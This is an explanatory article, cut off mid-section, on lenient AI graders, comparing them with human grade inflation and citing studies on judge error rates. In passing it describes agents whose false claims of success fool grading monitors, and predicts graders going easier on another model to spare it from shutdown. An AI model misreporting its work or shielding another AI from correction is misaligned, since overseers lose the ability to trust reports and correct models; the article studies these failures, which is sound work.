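# Leniency in AI graders and what research on grade inflation predicts

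## What does it mean for a grader to be lenient, and how is leniency measured?

A model grader is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores or approves work. The work may be a school essay, a computer program, a research paper or an answer from another language model. Researchers also call a model grader an "LLM judge" or an "autograder". *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses "autograder" for models that evaluate the output of other models.

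Model graders have three main uses, the first of which is measurement. A developer runs a new model on a set of questions, a grader marks the answers, and the share marked correct becomes the model's score. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that these scores feed directly into decisions about whether to release a model.

Model graders also approve actions. In the auto mode of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier reviews each action. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the default for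 Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers.

The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model therefore also learns from any errors in the grades.

### Kinds of leniency

Leniency is a grader's systematic tendency to score work above a reference standard for that work, and severity is the opposite tendency. A grader whose errors fall evenly on both sides of the standard is noisy but not lenient or severe.

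Three related terms describe more specific faults. Differential leniency means being generous to some authors, answers or situations but not others. Leniency drift means that work of the same quality receives higher grades over time. Grade compression means that grades crowd near the top of the scale, so they distinguish less between stronger and weaker work. Grade inflation, the more familiar term, is a rise in average grades that better work does not explain.

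The invented marks below, out of 10, show how each fault would look on the same four essays.

| Essay | Trusted mark | Lenient | Differentially lenient | Drifting, January | Drifting, June | Compressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

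The lenient grader adds two marks to every essay, which does not change their order. The differentially lenient grader marks three essays correctly but adds three marks to essay B, perhaps because its author is famous, and B moves from third place to first. This grader's average error is smaller than the lenient grader's, but it does more damage to the ranking. The drifting grader agrees with the trusted marks in January but gives exactly the same marks as the lenient grader by June, so distinguishing the two takes more than one round of grading. The compressing grader no longer separates A from B or C from D.

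Most of this vocabulary comes from research on human graders. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) lists effects that researchers had studied for about 75 years, including leniency, differential leniency and central tendency (giving too many marks near the middle of the scale).

### What to compare a grade with

A high average alone doesn't show that a grader is lenient. The compressing grader's 8.5 would be fair if all four essays were excellent. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) addresses this problem in the clinical examination that doctors take for membership of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians, where strict examiners are called "hawks" and generous ones "doves". Examiners see different candidates and mark different tasks, so a low average may only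 mean weak candidates or hard tasks.

Graders' averages are informative about leniency when the work they grade is of roughly equal quality. McManus and colleagues describe a 1974 analysis of an earlier version of the examination, in which one examiner saw 367 candidates and passed 46.3% of them, compared with a pass rate of 66.0% among the other candidates. If candidates were assigned to examiners at random, as the analysis assumed, the two groups were about equally able and the examiner was a hawk, or harsh grader.

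Studies of model graders use three kinds of reference. The most common is a set of trusted human grades for the same work. These take many hours to produce. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five language models had written on pupils' Python programs. Human grades may also be generous or harsh. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, and compared their grades with marks from essay-correction websites. Those sites did not record who had marked which essay. Any finding that a model is harsher than human graders therefore depends on the quality of the sites' marking, although the differences between the models do not.

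Random error in the human grades can make a second grader look lenient on weak essays and harsh on strong ones. A very low mark often means that the marker was unusually harsh on that essay, so almost any second grader will score it higher. On a scale of 0 to 1000, Sunkavalli's models placed the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human mark on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. The models appeared to use a much narrower range of marks than the humans did. To find out how much of this narrowing was real, Sunkavalli used English essays that two trained people had marked independently, sorted them by the first person's marks and compared the models' marks with the second person's. The narrowing remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other.

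When questions have objectively correct answers, leniency can be measured against an answer key instead of a human grader's marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Marking a wrong answer "correct" on such a benchmark is clearly a lenient error. This method doesn't work for essays or advice to a novice programmer, which have no answer key.

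A researcher can also measure a change in leniency without a true grade, by having the grader mark the same work under two conditions that differ in one respect. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine models to rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, then reversed the order of the questions. Four of the models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. The comments were identical, so the change must have come from the graders. This design measures how much a condition changes the grades, but not how lenient the grader was to begin with. For example, a grader that adds one mark for a famous name may still mark that work too harshly.

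Whether a grader is lenient, whether a cue makes it more lenient, and whether it becomes more lenient over time are thus separate questions that need different evidence. Comparison with human grades or an answer key can establish whether the grader is lenient. Measuring the effect of a cue needs the paired design, and measuring change over time needs the same work to be graded again later.

### Separating the grader from the work

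Often there is no trusted grade to compare against, and different graders have marked different work. The standard way to estimate severity in that situation is many-facet Rasch measurement, which John Linacre set out in 1989. It treats every mark as depending on several "facets": how good the work is, how hard the task is, how severe the grader is, and how hard it is to reach a given mark rather than the one below it.

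In the examination that McManus and colleagues studied, two examiners watched each candidate at the same time and marked independently, so any consistent difference between their marks came from the examiners. If A examines with B, B with C, and C with D, these comparisons put all four in order of severity, even though A and D never examined together. Ranking systems for tennis and chess players work the same way. The method requires comparisons that link all the examiners. When McManus and colleagues analysed two consecutive sittings alone, the examiners fell into 19 unconnected groups that could not be compared with one another.

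In mathematical form, the model concerns the choice between two neighbouring marks, such as "fail" and "pass":

log (probability of the higher mark ÷ probability of the lower mark) = quality of the work − difficulty of the task − severity of the grader − height of that step

A computer program searches for the set of values that best fits all the marks at once. The values are measured in logits, which are units of log-odds. If a candidate has an even chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks from one examiner, the odds with an examiner one logit more lenient are about 2.7 to 1, a 73% chance.

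McManus and colleagues applied the model to 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variation in marks, differences between examiners for 12% and differences between tasks for 1%. Adjusting for severity would have changed the result for about 4% of all candidates, with 2.6% passing instead of failing and 1.5% failing instead of passing. Examiners' severity was fairly stable. Among those who had seen at least 200 candidates, estimates from the earlier and later sittings correlated at 0.60.

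The procedure is easier with model graders, because every model can mark every piece of work. Each of the 12 models in Sunkavalli's study graded all 977 Brazilian essays three times, and the whole study, including its English essays and side experiments, cost about $460 in computing fees. Because no marks were missing, comparing the models' average marks gave the same order of severity as the Rasch analysis.

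The chain of comparisons measures only how severe graders are relative to each other. If every grader in a pool is equally generous, the model's estimates of work quality are too high, and the shared leniency does not show up in the results. Detecting it requires an outside standard to set the zero point. Sunkavalli used the human marks for this, and Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of each comment at values from an earlier study with human raters.

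The basic model also assumes that a grader is equally severe towards everyone and throughout a sequence of marking, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out. Differential leniency and drift violate these assumptions, so analysts have to add terms for them. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for the group that a hateful comment targeted. Of the 126 combinations of AI model and group, 82 showed a significant departure from the AI model's usual severity, and all nine AI models were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful. Testing programmes already have reason to run such checks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites frameworks that treat an automated grader as another rater and require its users to demonstrate its agreement, severity and fairness.

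### Why correlation with human grades misses leniency

Developers usually check a model grader by comparing its judgments with those of humans. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists the common measures: the percentage of cases in which model and human agree; Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement; and Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders.

Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so adding the same amount to every mark in one set doesn't change it. In the table above, the lenient grader's marks correlate perfectly with the trusted ones. The correlation is 0.89 for the compressing grader, the most generous of all, and 0.53 for the differentially lenient grader. Correlation falls when a grader puts the essays in the wrong order, but it doesn't show whether the marks are too high or too low overall.

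Real graders behave like the invented ones. Sunkavalli's 12 models all correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so by that measure they were nearly interchangeable, but their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1000. The most generous model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), two model graders correlated at 0.895, although one scored the same answers 0.122 higher on average. The paper takes the high correlation as support for its grading method, which is reasonable for ranking models but doesn't show whether their scores are at the right level.

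Measures of absolute agreement fall when one grader is more generous than another, but they also fall when graders disagree at random. Dubois and colleagues show this with simulated data in which Krippendorff's alpha, a common agreement score, was below zero. Agreement rose substantially when they removed each grader's average generosity, so most of what looked like random disagreement was a consistent difference in generosity between graders.

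A quick way to check for differences in severity is to compare graders' agreement on rank order with their agreement on absolute scores. If they agree on rank order but not on scores, a difference in severity is the likely cause. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in German public administration, made this comparison for three model graders and found nearly identical figures for both. The graders disagreed about which answers were better, so adjusting for leniency would not have reconciled them.

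### Graders that only pass or fail

Many model graders return only a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or "allow" or "block". Such a grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good work it passes, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad work it fails. A lenient grader has a high TPR and a low TNR.

The pass rate that such a grader reports has two sources: good work that it rightly passes and bad work that it wrongly passes. If g is the true share of good work, then

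observed pass rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

A grader with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, close to what Jain and colleagues measured for models that checked programming feedback, passes 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. If it marks a model that is right 92.5% of the time, the right answers it passes make up 88.8% of the total and the wrong ones 5.6%, so the reported score is 94.4%, about two points too high. If it marks a model that is right half the time, those shares are 48% and 37.5%, and the reported score is 85.5%. The true gap between the two models is 42.5 points, but the gap between their reported scores is only about 9.

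Collot and colleagues show that the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, a quantity known in medical testing as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a grader that guesses, and 0.21 here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of a grader that passes everything, so that every model scores 100% whatever its quality.

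Lee and colleagues also derive the true score at which the bias changes direction, which is about 95% for the grader in the example. Below that point the grader inflates scores, more so for worse work. Above it the grader slightly deflates them, so a flawless model would score 96%. The same grader can therefore look accurate on strong work and very generous on weak work with no change in its behaviour, which is a good reason to report TPR and TNR separately.

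Overall accuracy hides leniency when most of the work is good. On the first model, the grader is right about 91% of the time because there is little bad work to miss. A grader that passed everything without reading it would be right slightly more often, at 92.5%. On the second model, the grader's accuracy falls to 60.5%. In Jain and colleagues' data, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader could be highly accurate and still miss most of the mistakes.

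The more lenient of two graders can have the higher accuracy. Collot and colleagues compared two graders that screened 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated policy. The stricter grader caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while the more lenient one caught 57% and cleared 92%. The lenient grader's accuracy was 90%, compared with 85% for the stricter one. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing graders by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable responses cleared. It was 81% for the stricter grader and 75% for the lenient one.

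Anyone who knows the two rates can correct a biased pass rate by solving the formula for g, as long as the rates are the same for every model being compared. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and the grader's TPR is 0.96 for both but its TNR is 0.25 for one and 0.50 for the other. The grader passes 89.7% of the first model's answers and 82.2% of the second's, a gap of 7.5 points, though the models are equally accurate. Fiedler found large differences in error rates between models on the MMLU-Pro biology questions. With Gemma 4 31B as grader, J was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Mistral Large, a grader from another company, showed a similar gap. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, one comparison produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one.

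## Why have teachers' grades risen?

Nobody collects American college grades systematically, according to Conversable Economist's *Grade Inflation Update* (2016), so the national record depends on individual researchers. Stuart Rojstaczer and Christopher Healy have the largest collection. Their *Grading in American Colleges and Universities* (2010) used grades from more than 160 institutions, with long historical records for over 80. Average grades rose in the 1930s and 1940s, jumped in the 1960s, stayed level or fell for about a decade, and began to rise again in the 1980s. Since the 1960s, the rise has averaged about 0.1 per decade on a scale where an A is 4 and a B is 3. Rojstaczer and Healy's later update, covering more than 400 colleges, put the average at about 2.85 in 1983 and 3.15 in 2013.

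The rise in grades has changed which grades students usually get. MPR News' *Why that 4.0 GPA isn't so rare* (2011) reports Rojstaczer and Healy's finding that about 43% of letter grades were As, 28 percentage points more than in 1960. The share of Bs had hardly changed, so As had replaced Cs, Ds and Fs. In *Where All Grades Are Above Average*, Rojstaczer (2003) described his own part in this. He had not given a C at Duke University for more than two years, and when a class was weak he lowered his grades only to between A-minus and B-minus.

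According to Inside Higher Ed, Evangeleen Pattison, Eric Grodsky and Chandra Muller used transcripts from federal surveys and found that average grades at four-year colleges fell across their data for 1972, 1982 and 1992. This conflicts less with the evidence of rising grades than it seems to, because the rise has not been steady. Their dates include the decade when grades were flat but miss the jump of the 1960s and everything after 1992.

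Harvard is an extreme case. Amanda Claybaugh, its dean of undergraduate education, reports in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (2025) that As made up 24% of grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. She says grades in most courses rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster later in the decade, jumped in the year of remote teaching, and then levelled off. Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) points out that eligibility for the highest honours now depends on grade averages calculated to five decimal places.

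These figures alone don't show that Harvard's graders became lenient. Students reported 6.30 hours of work outside class for each course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015, and some may well have produced better work. Claybaugh's case for inflation rests partly on Harvard's definition of an A as work of "exceptional quality", since it is hard to believe that 60% of grades went to such work. It also rests on a survey of faculty, nearly all of whom were seriously concerned about grading. The committee also argues that an A marks distinction relative to other students, so better work should raise the bar for an A instead of producing more As. That argument is about compression, and it would hold even if every student with an A had earned the grade.

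### How much of the rise is leniency?

Average grades can rise without graders becoming more lenient if students improve or move to easier courses. Hernández-Julián and Looney (2016), in *Measuring inflation in grades*, separated these effects with methods economists use to measure price inflation. A family's food bill may go up because prices rose or because the family buys better food, so a price index compares the cost of the same basket of goods from year to year. Applied to grades, this method estimates how much the average would have risen if the mix of students and courses had stayed the same.

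Hernández-Julián and Looney studied grades at a large public university, which Sievertsen (2022, *Assessments in Education*) identifies as Clemson University in South Carolina. About a quarter of the rise in grades between 1982 and 2001 came from students moving towards departments that had always graded more easily. Another quarter came from better students, as measured by characteristics such as scores on the SAT, a college entrance test. Less than half remained unexplained, which they call "inflation".

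The unexplained part could include better teaching and extra student effort that entrance tests don't capture, as well as leniency. Sievertsen thinks more lenient grading is the likely cause, and national figures give some support. The share of American high school students with top grades rose from 39% in 1998 to 47% in 2016, while SAT scores showed no similar improvement. Still, about half of the rise at Clemson required no change in how anyone graded. A rise in a model grader's average scores needs the same check for other causes, such as improvement in the models being graded or a switch to easier tests by developers.

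### England's two years without exams

England provides a cleaner comparison. Most English students heading for university take A level exams at about 18. In 2020 and 2021 the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the exams, and teachers' judgments replaced them. The table shows the share of grades at A or above and at C or above in those years and in the exam years just before and after.

| Year | Basis of grades | A or above | C or above |
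|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% | 75.5% |
| 2020 | Teachers | 38.1% | 87.5% |
| 2021 | Teachers | 44.3% | 88.2% |
| 2022 | Exams | 35.9% | 82.1% |
| 2023 | Exams | 26.5% | 75.4% |

The figures for A or above come from three official guides: *Guide to AS and A level results for England, 2021* (2021), *Guide to AS and A level results in England, summer 2022* (2022) and *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2023* (2023). Those for C or above come from *Infographics for A level results, 2024 (accessible)* (2024). The infographics also show that the number of students who got three A*s, the highest grade, rose from 2,785 in 2019 to 12,945 in 2021, then fell to 3,820 in 2023.

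Students are very unlikely to have improved so much for two years and then declined again, so the change in method must account for most of the jump. Grades came down gradually after exams resumed. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, planned the return to normal over two years, and the grading in 2023 still made allowances for disruption. Exam grades therefore depend partly on an outside body's decision about standards, which it then defends. Grades have stayed fairly steady since. Ofqual's *A level and level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) gives 28.3% at A or above, compared with 28.2% a year earlier.

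Ofqual has an innocent explanation for the generous grades of 2020. In interviews described in its *Executive summary* (2020), almost all the teachers said they had generally predicted how students would do on a "good day". Some students have a bad day in every exam season, but teachers cannot know in advance which ones. When two students are on the border between grades, an exam will typically give one the higher grade and the other the lower, while a teacher who can't choose between them gives both the higher one. Ofqual's *Teacher judgements in 2021* (2021) concludes that teachers had not lowered the standard they required for a grade.

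For this to explain the whole rise of 12.9 points, about 26% of all entries would have to be borderline, assuming each had an even chance of an A in the exam and every teacher awarded the A. That is possible, since a good day might also lift students who were some way below the border. However much of the rise it explains, this mechanism makes grades lenient without anyone lowering a standard. It could affect any grader that decides doubtful cases one at a time.

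The rise in 2021 is harder to interpret. Teachers graded students using evidence such as mock exams and class tests, and only on what their schools had managed to teach. The official guide suggests that teachers may have given students the benefit of the doubt across these many assessments. Exam boards checked samples of the work and found that it largely supported the grades, so some of the extra As may reflect an easier task.

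### What teachers gain from grading generously

Doubtful cases can explain a sudden jump in grades, but a rise over decades must come from pressure that persists or grows. Most explanations concern what happens to teachers who grade strictly.

Student evaluations are often blamed for the rise in grades. Rojstaczer and Healy consider them a likely influence since the 1980s, because colleges now commonly require them. Harvard made evaluations compulsory for faculty after a vote in 2008. Since then, according to Claybaugh, teaching fellows have worried that low scores will hurt their job prospects, and junior professors have worried about tenure.

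Student evaluations appear to favour easy graders. The economist Thayer Morrill reviews the evidence in *Degrading the Grade* (2026). Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari found that teachers who gave higher grades got better evaluations, while more effective teachers got worse ones. Carrell and West studied students who were randomly assigned to professors, so strong students could not choose particular teachers. They found that evaluations rewarded teaching that raised current performance at the expense of later learning. Warnick, Light and Yim found that evaluations were about three times as strongly correlated with an instructor's leniency as with how much the instructor's students learned.

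The size of the effect is disputed. Harvard's own analysis found that grades only weakly predicted evaluation scores, and that workload didn't predict them at all. This is consistent with the finding of Warnick and colleagues, since one correlation can be three times as large as another and still be weak. But a weak correlation means that an instructor who raises grades to get better evaluations may gain very little. Claybaugh reports that Harvard's faculty believe in the connection anyway, and the belief is enough to change how they grade.

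Competition for students also pushes grades up. At Harvard, good enrolments guarantee teaching for graduate students and improve a department's chances of hiring. One professor told Claybaugh that grading was "in a race to the bottom". The Harvard College committee calls this a collective-action problem because an instructor who is alone in grading strictly loses students to colleagues, so many who would like to use more of the scale don't dare to. Schools compete for students too. Sievertsen cites a study by Wikström and Wikström that found more grade inflation in Swedish municipalities where schools competed more. Rojstaczer and Healy date the grading gap between private and public colleges in the United States to the 1950s, when graduate schools began to rely on grade averages. Private colleges now grade students 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than public colleges grade students of similar ability.

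A low grade also takes more work to defend than a high one, because students rarely complain about an A. Claybaugh's respondents described students' approach to assignments as "increasingly litigious", and one said that grading accurately required "burdensome material preparation and rhetorical positioning". About half of the faculty surveyed said they could not award the grades students had earned. Some of the pressure came from concern for students. For a decade, Harvard had reminded its faculty that students arrived with unequal preparation, family difficulties and stress, and many instructors responded by relaxing requirements and raising grades.

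Vague standards make it easier to give way to all these pressures. Harvard's rules reserve the A for work of "extraordinary distinction" but don't define how good or how rare such work must be. The committee writes that this leaves instructors "unmoored". A vague standard could just as well let a grader become harsher, but these pressures push grades up. Rojstaczer and Healy's comparison of subjects loosely fits this account, as science departments grade about 0.4 points below humanities departments, where right answers are less clear-cut. But the gap may also reflect differences in demand for courses, and it has existed for at least 40 years, so it can't explain the rise.

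### An instructor who knows the right standard

Morrill uses a mathematical model of these incentives to ask why instructors would choose to give different shares of As even when they teach the same course to similar students and all know what share would be best for the students.

Each instructor picks a share of As, g, between 0 and 1. Morrill sets the best share at one half for simplicity. The instructor's payoff is

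payoff = −(μ/2)(g − ½)² + bg − θg(1 − g)

The first term is conscientiousness, with μ measuring how much the instructor dislikes departing from the right standard. In the second term, b is the net private gain from leniency. It combines better evaluations with the effect of a larger class, which some instructors want and others regard as extra work, so b can be positive or negative. The last term is the effort of grading, with θ measuring how burdensome the instructor finds it. Effort is greatest when half the class gets an A, because close decisions are most common then, and it falls to zero when everyone or no one gets one.

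Setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives the instructor's choice:

g = ½ + b/(μ − 2θ)

The formula holds as long as μ is larger than 2θ and the answer lies between 0 and 1. Suppose μ is 1 and b is 0.1, so the instructor gains a little from leniency. If θ is 0.1, the instructor gives As to 62.5% of the class. If grading is more tiresome, with θ at 0.3, the share rises to 75%. An instructor who prefers small classes and has a b of −0.1 gives As to 37.5% and 25% of the class in the same two cases. When b is zero, the share is 50% however tiresome the grading is. Saving effort therefore strengthens an instructor's existing leniency or harshness but doesn't create either.

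Morrill acknowledges that this last result depends on setting the best share of As at exactly one half. If 80% of the class deserved As, the desire to save effort would push an otherwise neutral instructor towards giving more of them, because giving everyone an A would change few grades and remove all the hard decisions. If only 20% deserved As, the same desire would push the instructor towards giving fewer.

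The model can account for large differences between instructors. At North Carolina State University in spring 2025, 16.7% of students in one section of an introductory economics course received As, compared with 80.5% in another. Students may differ between sections, for example between early and late classes, but Morrill doubts that this explains such a gap. The model is less useful for explaining why grades rise over time. If positive and negative values of b balance out across instructors, the average grade is right. Grades rise only if the incentives change, for example if evaluations start to matter more for promotion or instructors start to care less about the right standard.

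### Which of these causes could affect a model grader?

Incentives can affect a language model's grades if the people who build or choose it gain from high grades, even though the model itself does not need tenure or enrollments. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) models three parties: society, which wants to identify people with some quality; an evaluator, which designs the test; and a subject, who tries to pass it. The evaluator has its own interests, so it may pass people society would not want to pass. With grade inflation, students and universities both benefit from high grades, while employers and others who rely on the grades lose information.

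The developer of an AI system could be in the university's position. It benefits from a generous grader when it reports a new model's score, and it often chooses the grader and writes its instructions. Engineers are likely to look more closely at answers the grader failed than at wrong answers it passed, and so to fix undue harshness more often than undue leniency. Over many revisions, this would make the grader more lenient even if no one intended it.

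But developers also have reasons to want strict graders when the grades train a new model or approve an agent's actions. In terms of Morrill's model, b could be positive or negative, depending on what the grades are for.

Training may also make AI graders lenient. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments of their answers. If people prefer encouraging feedback to accurate criticism, this training will make the models more encouraging, much as student evaluations may do to instructors. The models could then grade leniently even when no author will read the grade.

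For an AI grader, the rough counterpart of a teacher's grading effort is computation, since checking every step of a long answer takes more of it than glancing at the conclusion. When most of the work is good, the easiest habit is to pass everything. Like teachers, AI graders may face repeated complaints when they discuss a grade in conversation, but not when they mark a file of answers once. Competition for enrolment has the weakest counterpart, which is that developers can replace a strict grader with a more generous one.

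Only experiments can show whether this analogy between teachers and model graders holds. Even if a model grades like a teacher, the cause may be different. For example, a model might favour famous authors because it learned from text that praises them, without any incentive to do so.

### Eight predictions

The research on human grading suggests the following predictions about model graders.

1. Model graders will be more generous where standards are vague. A grader asked for "quality out of 10" should exceed trusted marks by more than one with an answer key or a precise list of requirements. If vague instructions made graders noisier or harsher instead, the prediction would fail.

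2. The author's identity will change the grade. The same work should score higher under a prestigious name than with no name. The evidence above supports this only indirectly: England's teachers knew their students and gave them the benefit of the doubt, but exam boards found no evidence of systematic bias towards any group.

3. Model graders will be kinder to their own work. Good grades reflect well on a teacher's own instruction, as Sievertsen notes, so teachers who grade their own students are partly judging themselves. A model grader should score a text higher if it wrote the text, or if someone tells it that it did.

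4. Grades will rise when a low grade would hurt someone. Rojstaczer stopped giving Cs when a C had become a serious mark against a student, and Harvard's faculty feel the pressure of students' applications to medical and law schools. A model grader told that a low score will cost a student a place, or cause a developer to shut down another model, should therefore become more lenient.

5. Liking and pressure will raise grades. Friendly conversation, flattery and repeated objections should all raise the score of unchanged work, and they should have more effect when the grader talks with the author than when it only reads the work.

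6. Grades for the same work will drift upwards over time. This is the least secure of the eight. Human grades rose as incentives and colleagues' habits changed, while a model whose parameters and instructions stay fixed has nothing comparable to push it. Drift is more plausible when developers update the grader, when a conversation grows long, or when the grader's own scores feed into its training.

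7. The main harm will come from lost information. Morrill argues that employers can get used to a higher average, but not to the same grade meaning different things in different classes. Uniform leniency in a model grader should therefore do less damage than compression or differential leniency.

8. Structural remedies will work better than exhortation. Changing what the grader sees, or fixing its standard from outside, should reduce leniency more than telling it to be strict. When Yale circulated data on grades in the hope of influencing its faculty, grades stayed high. Harvard's recent experience is mixed. The share of As fell by nearly seven percentage points after Claybaugh's report, according to Fox News, before the faculty's new limit on As took effect. In philosophy courses, however, the share rose from 62% to 66% in the latest year, by the figures in Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for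 the Cap on A’s*. Exhortation might also work better on models than on professors, because a model grader that becomes stricter has no students to lose to a more generous colleague.

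## How generous are model graders when nothing is done to sway them?

Most of the eight predictions concern things that might change a model grader's marks, such as a famous name or a friendly conversation. Judging the size of any change requires knowing how generous these graders are to begin with, which depends heavily on the task. Model graders tend to pass bad work when checking for mistakes, but mark school essays more harshly than people do.

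### Checking work for mistakes

The error rates in the earlier worked example came from an experiment on feedback for beginners. Jain and colleagues gave 14 models 366 faulty Python programs that pupils had written for 69 assignments. Each model corrected the programs and wrote comments explaining the mistakes, and then all 14 models judged all the comments. They had to find the mistakes in the program and compare them with the correction before calling each comment valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, about 6,000, and found 453 invalid. Most of these suggested something incorrect, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the pupil's program.

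Most of the graders passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any grader. The graders also tended to miss the same invalid comments. More than a quarter of these were passed by all 14 graders, and only 2% were caught by all 14.

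In an earlier study, *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found leniency on a much easier task. Models marked short answers to 400 trivia questions, with the correct answers provided for reference. To estimate leniency, the researchers assumed that a grader judges some answers properly and guesses on the rest, then calculated how often it marked an answer correct when guessing. An even-handed grader would do so half the time. The figure was 69% for GPT-4 Turbo, 90% for Llama 3 70B and 99% for Llama 2 70B, but only 19% for JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained specifically for grading.

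The lenient errors were mostly about incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both caught more than 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but GPT-4 Turbo caught 34% of answers that were too vague, and Llama 3 70B caught 23%. One vague answer to a question about the five Tudor monarchs was "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which leaves out three of the numerals. Many teachers would accept that answer too, so some of this leniency is a disagreement about how strict the marking should be.

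The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones show a similar tendency when they judge AI agents. *OSReward* (2026) tested graders that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Overall, the graders wrongly accepted failed attempts three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. For the strongest graders, the ratio was about two to one. The graders relied much more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots, so they often accepted a failed attempt that ended with a claim of success. A few graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, were strict.

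Some automated checkers are too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on the graders used in training, concludes that model graders lean towards accepting answers, but it cites one, AceMath-7B-RM, that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work instead of judging it themselves. Every model's programs were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid ones. A likely reason is that a program written in advance rejects any valid solution its checks don't cover, whereas a model reading the work can accept a wrong solution because it looks plausible.

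### Rating chief executives and job applicants

Performance ratings have no correct answers to check them against, and managers are known for rating generously. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether a model does the same. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the 2024 performance of each chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") through 3 ("meets expectations") to 5 ("outstanding"). The table compares the results with ratings of employees at real firms, which Rilke and Sliwka collected from earlier studies.

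| Who was rated | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, by GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.4% | 60.6% | 36.8% | 2.2% |
| US managers of a multinational firm | 0.0% | 1.5% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| German managers of the same firm | 0.1% | 2.8% | 74.1% | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| Employees of a more generous firm | 0.1% | 0.7% | 17.1% | 50.0% | 32.2% |
| Chief executives, by GPT-5-mini using fifths | 0.2% | 3.4% | 49.3% | 33.6% | 13.5% |

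GPT-5-mini's ratings are very close to those of the multinational's American managers. But this doesn't show that either set is too high, since nearly all the chief executives of large companies might really meet expectations.

The last row of the table is stronger evidence. In that test, Rilke and Sliwka told GPT-5-mini to give a 1 to the worst fifth of S&P 500 chief executives, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. The model put only 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth, where 20% belong by definition. Its ratings averaged about 3.6, when the correct average is 3. Knowing too little to tell the executives apart could justify rating most of them 3, but it wouldn't explain an average above 3.

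In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote 540 short applications for three junior jobs, following instructions about which fifth of applications each should belong to in quality. A separate instance of the same model then rated them without seeing those instructions. On the scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave the lowest rating to just one application, though about 108 were meant to be in the bottom fifth. Even when it rated by fifths, it gave a 4 out of 5 to nearly all the applications that were meant to be average.

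These high ratings have an innocent explanation that doesn't apply to the chief executives. The grader was told to find the "top 20% of applications" but not which applications to compare them with, and the applications that GPT-5-mini wrote to be average may be better than many that real graduates send. Seeing several applications together would help the grader work out the standard.

Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini rate people in groups of three or five. The next table shows the results for ratings by fifths.

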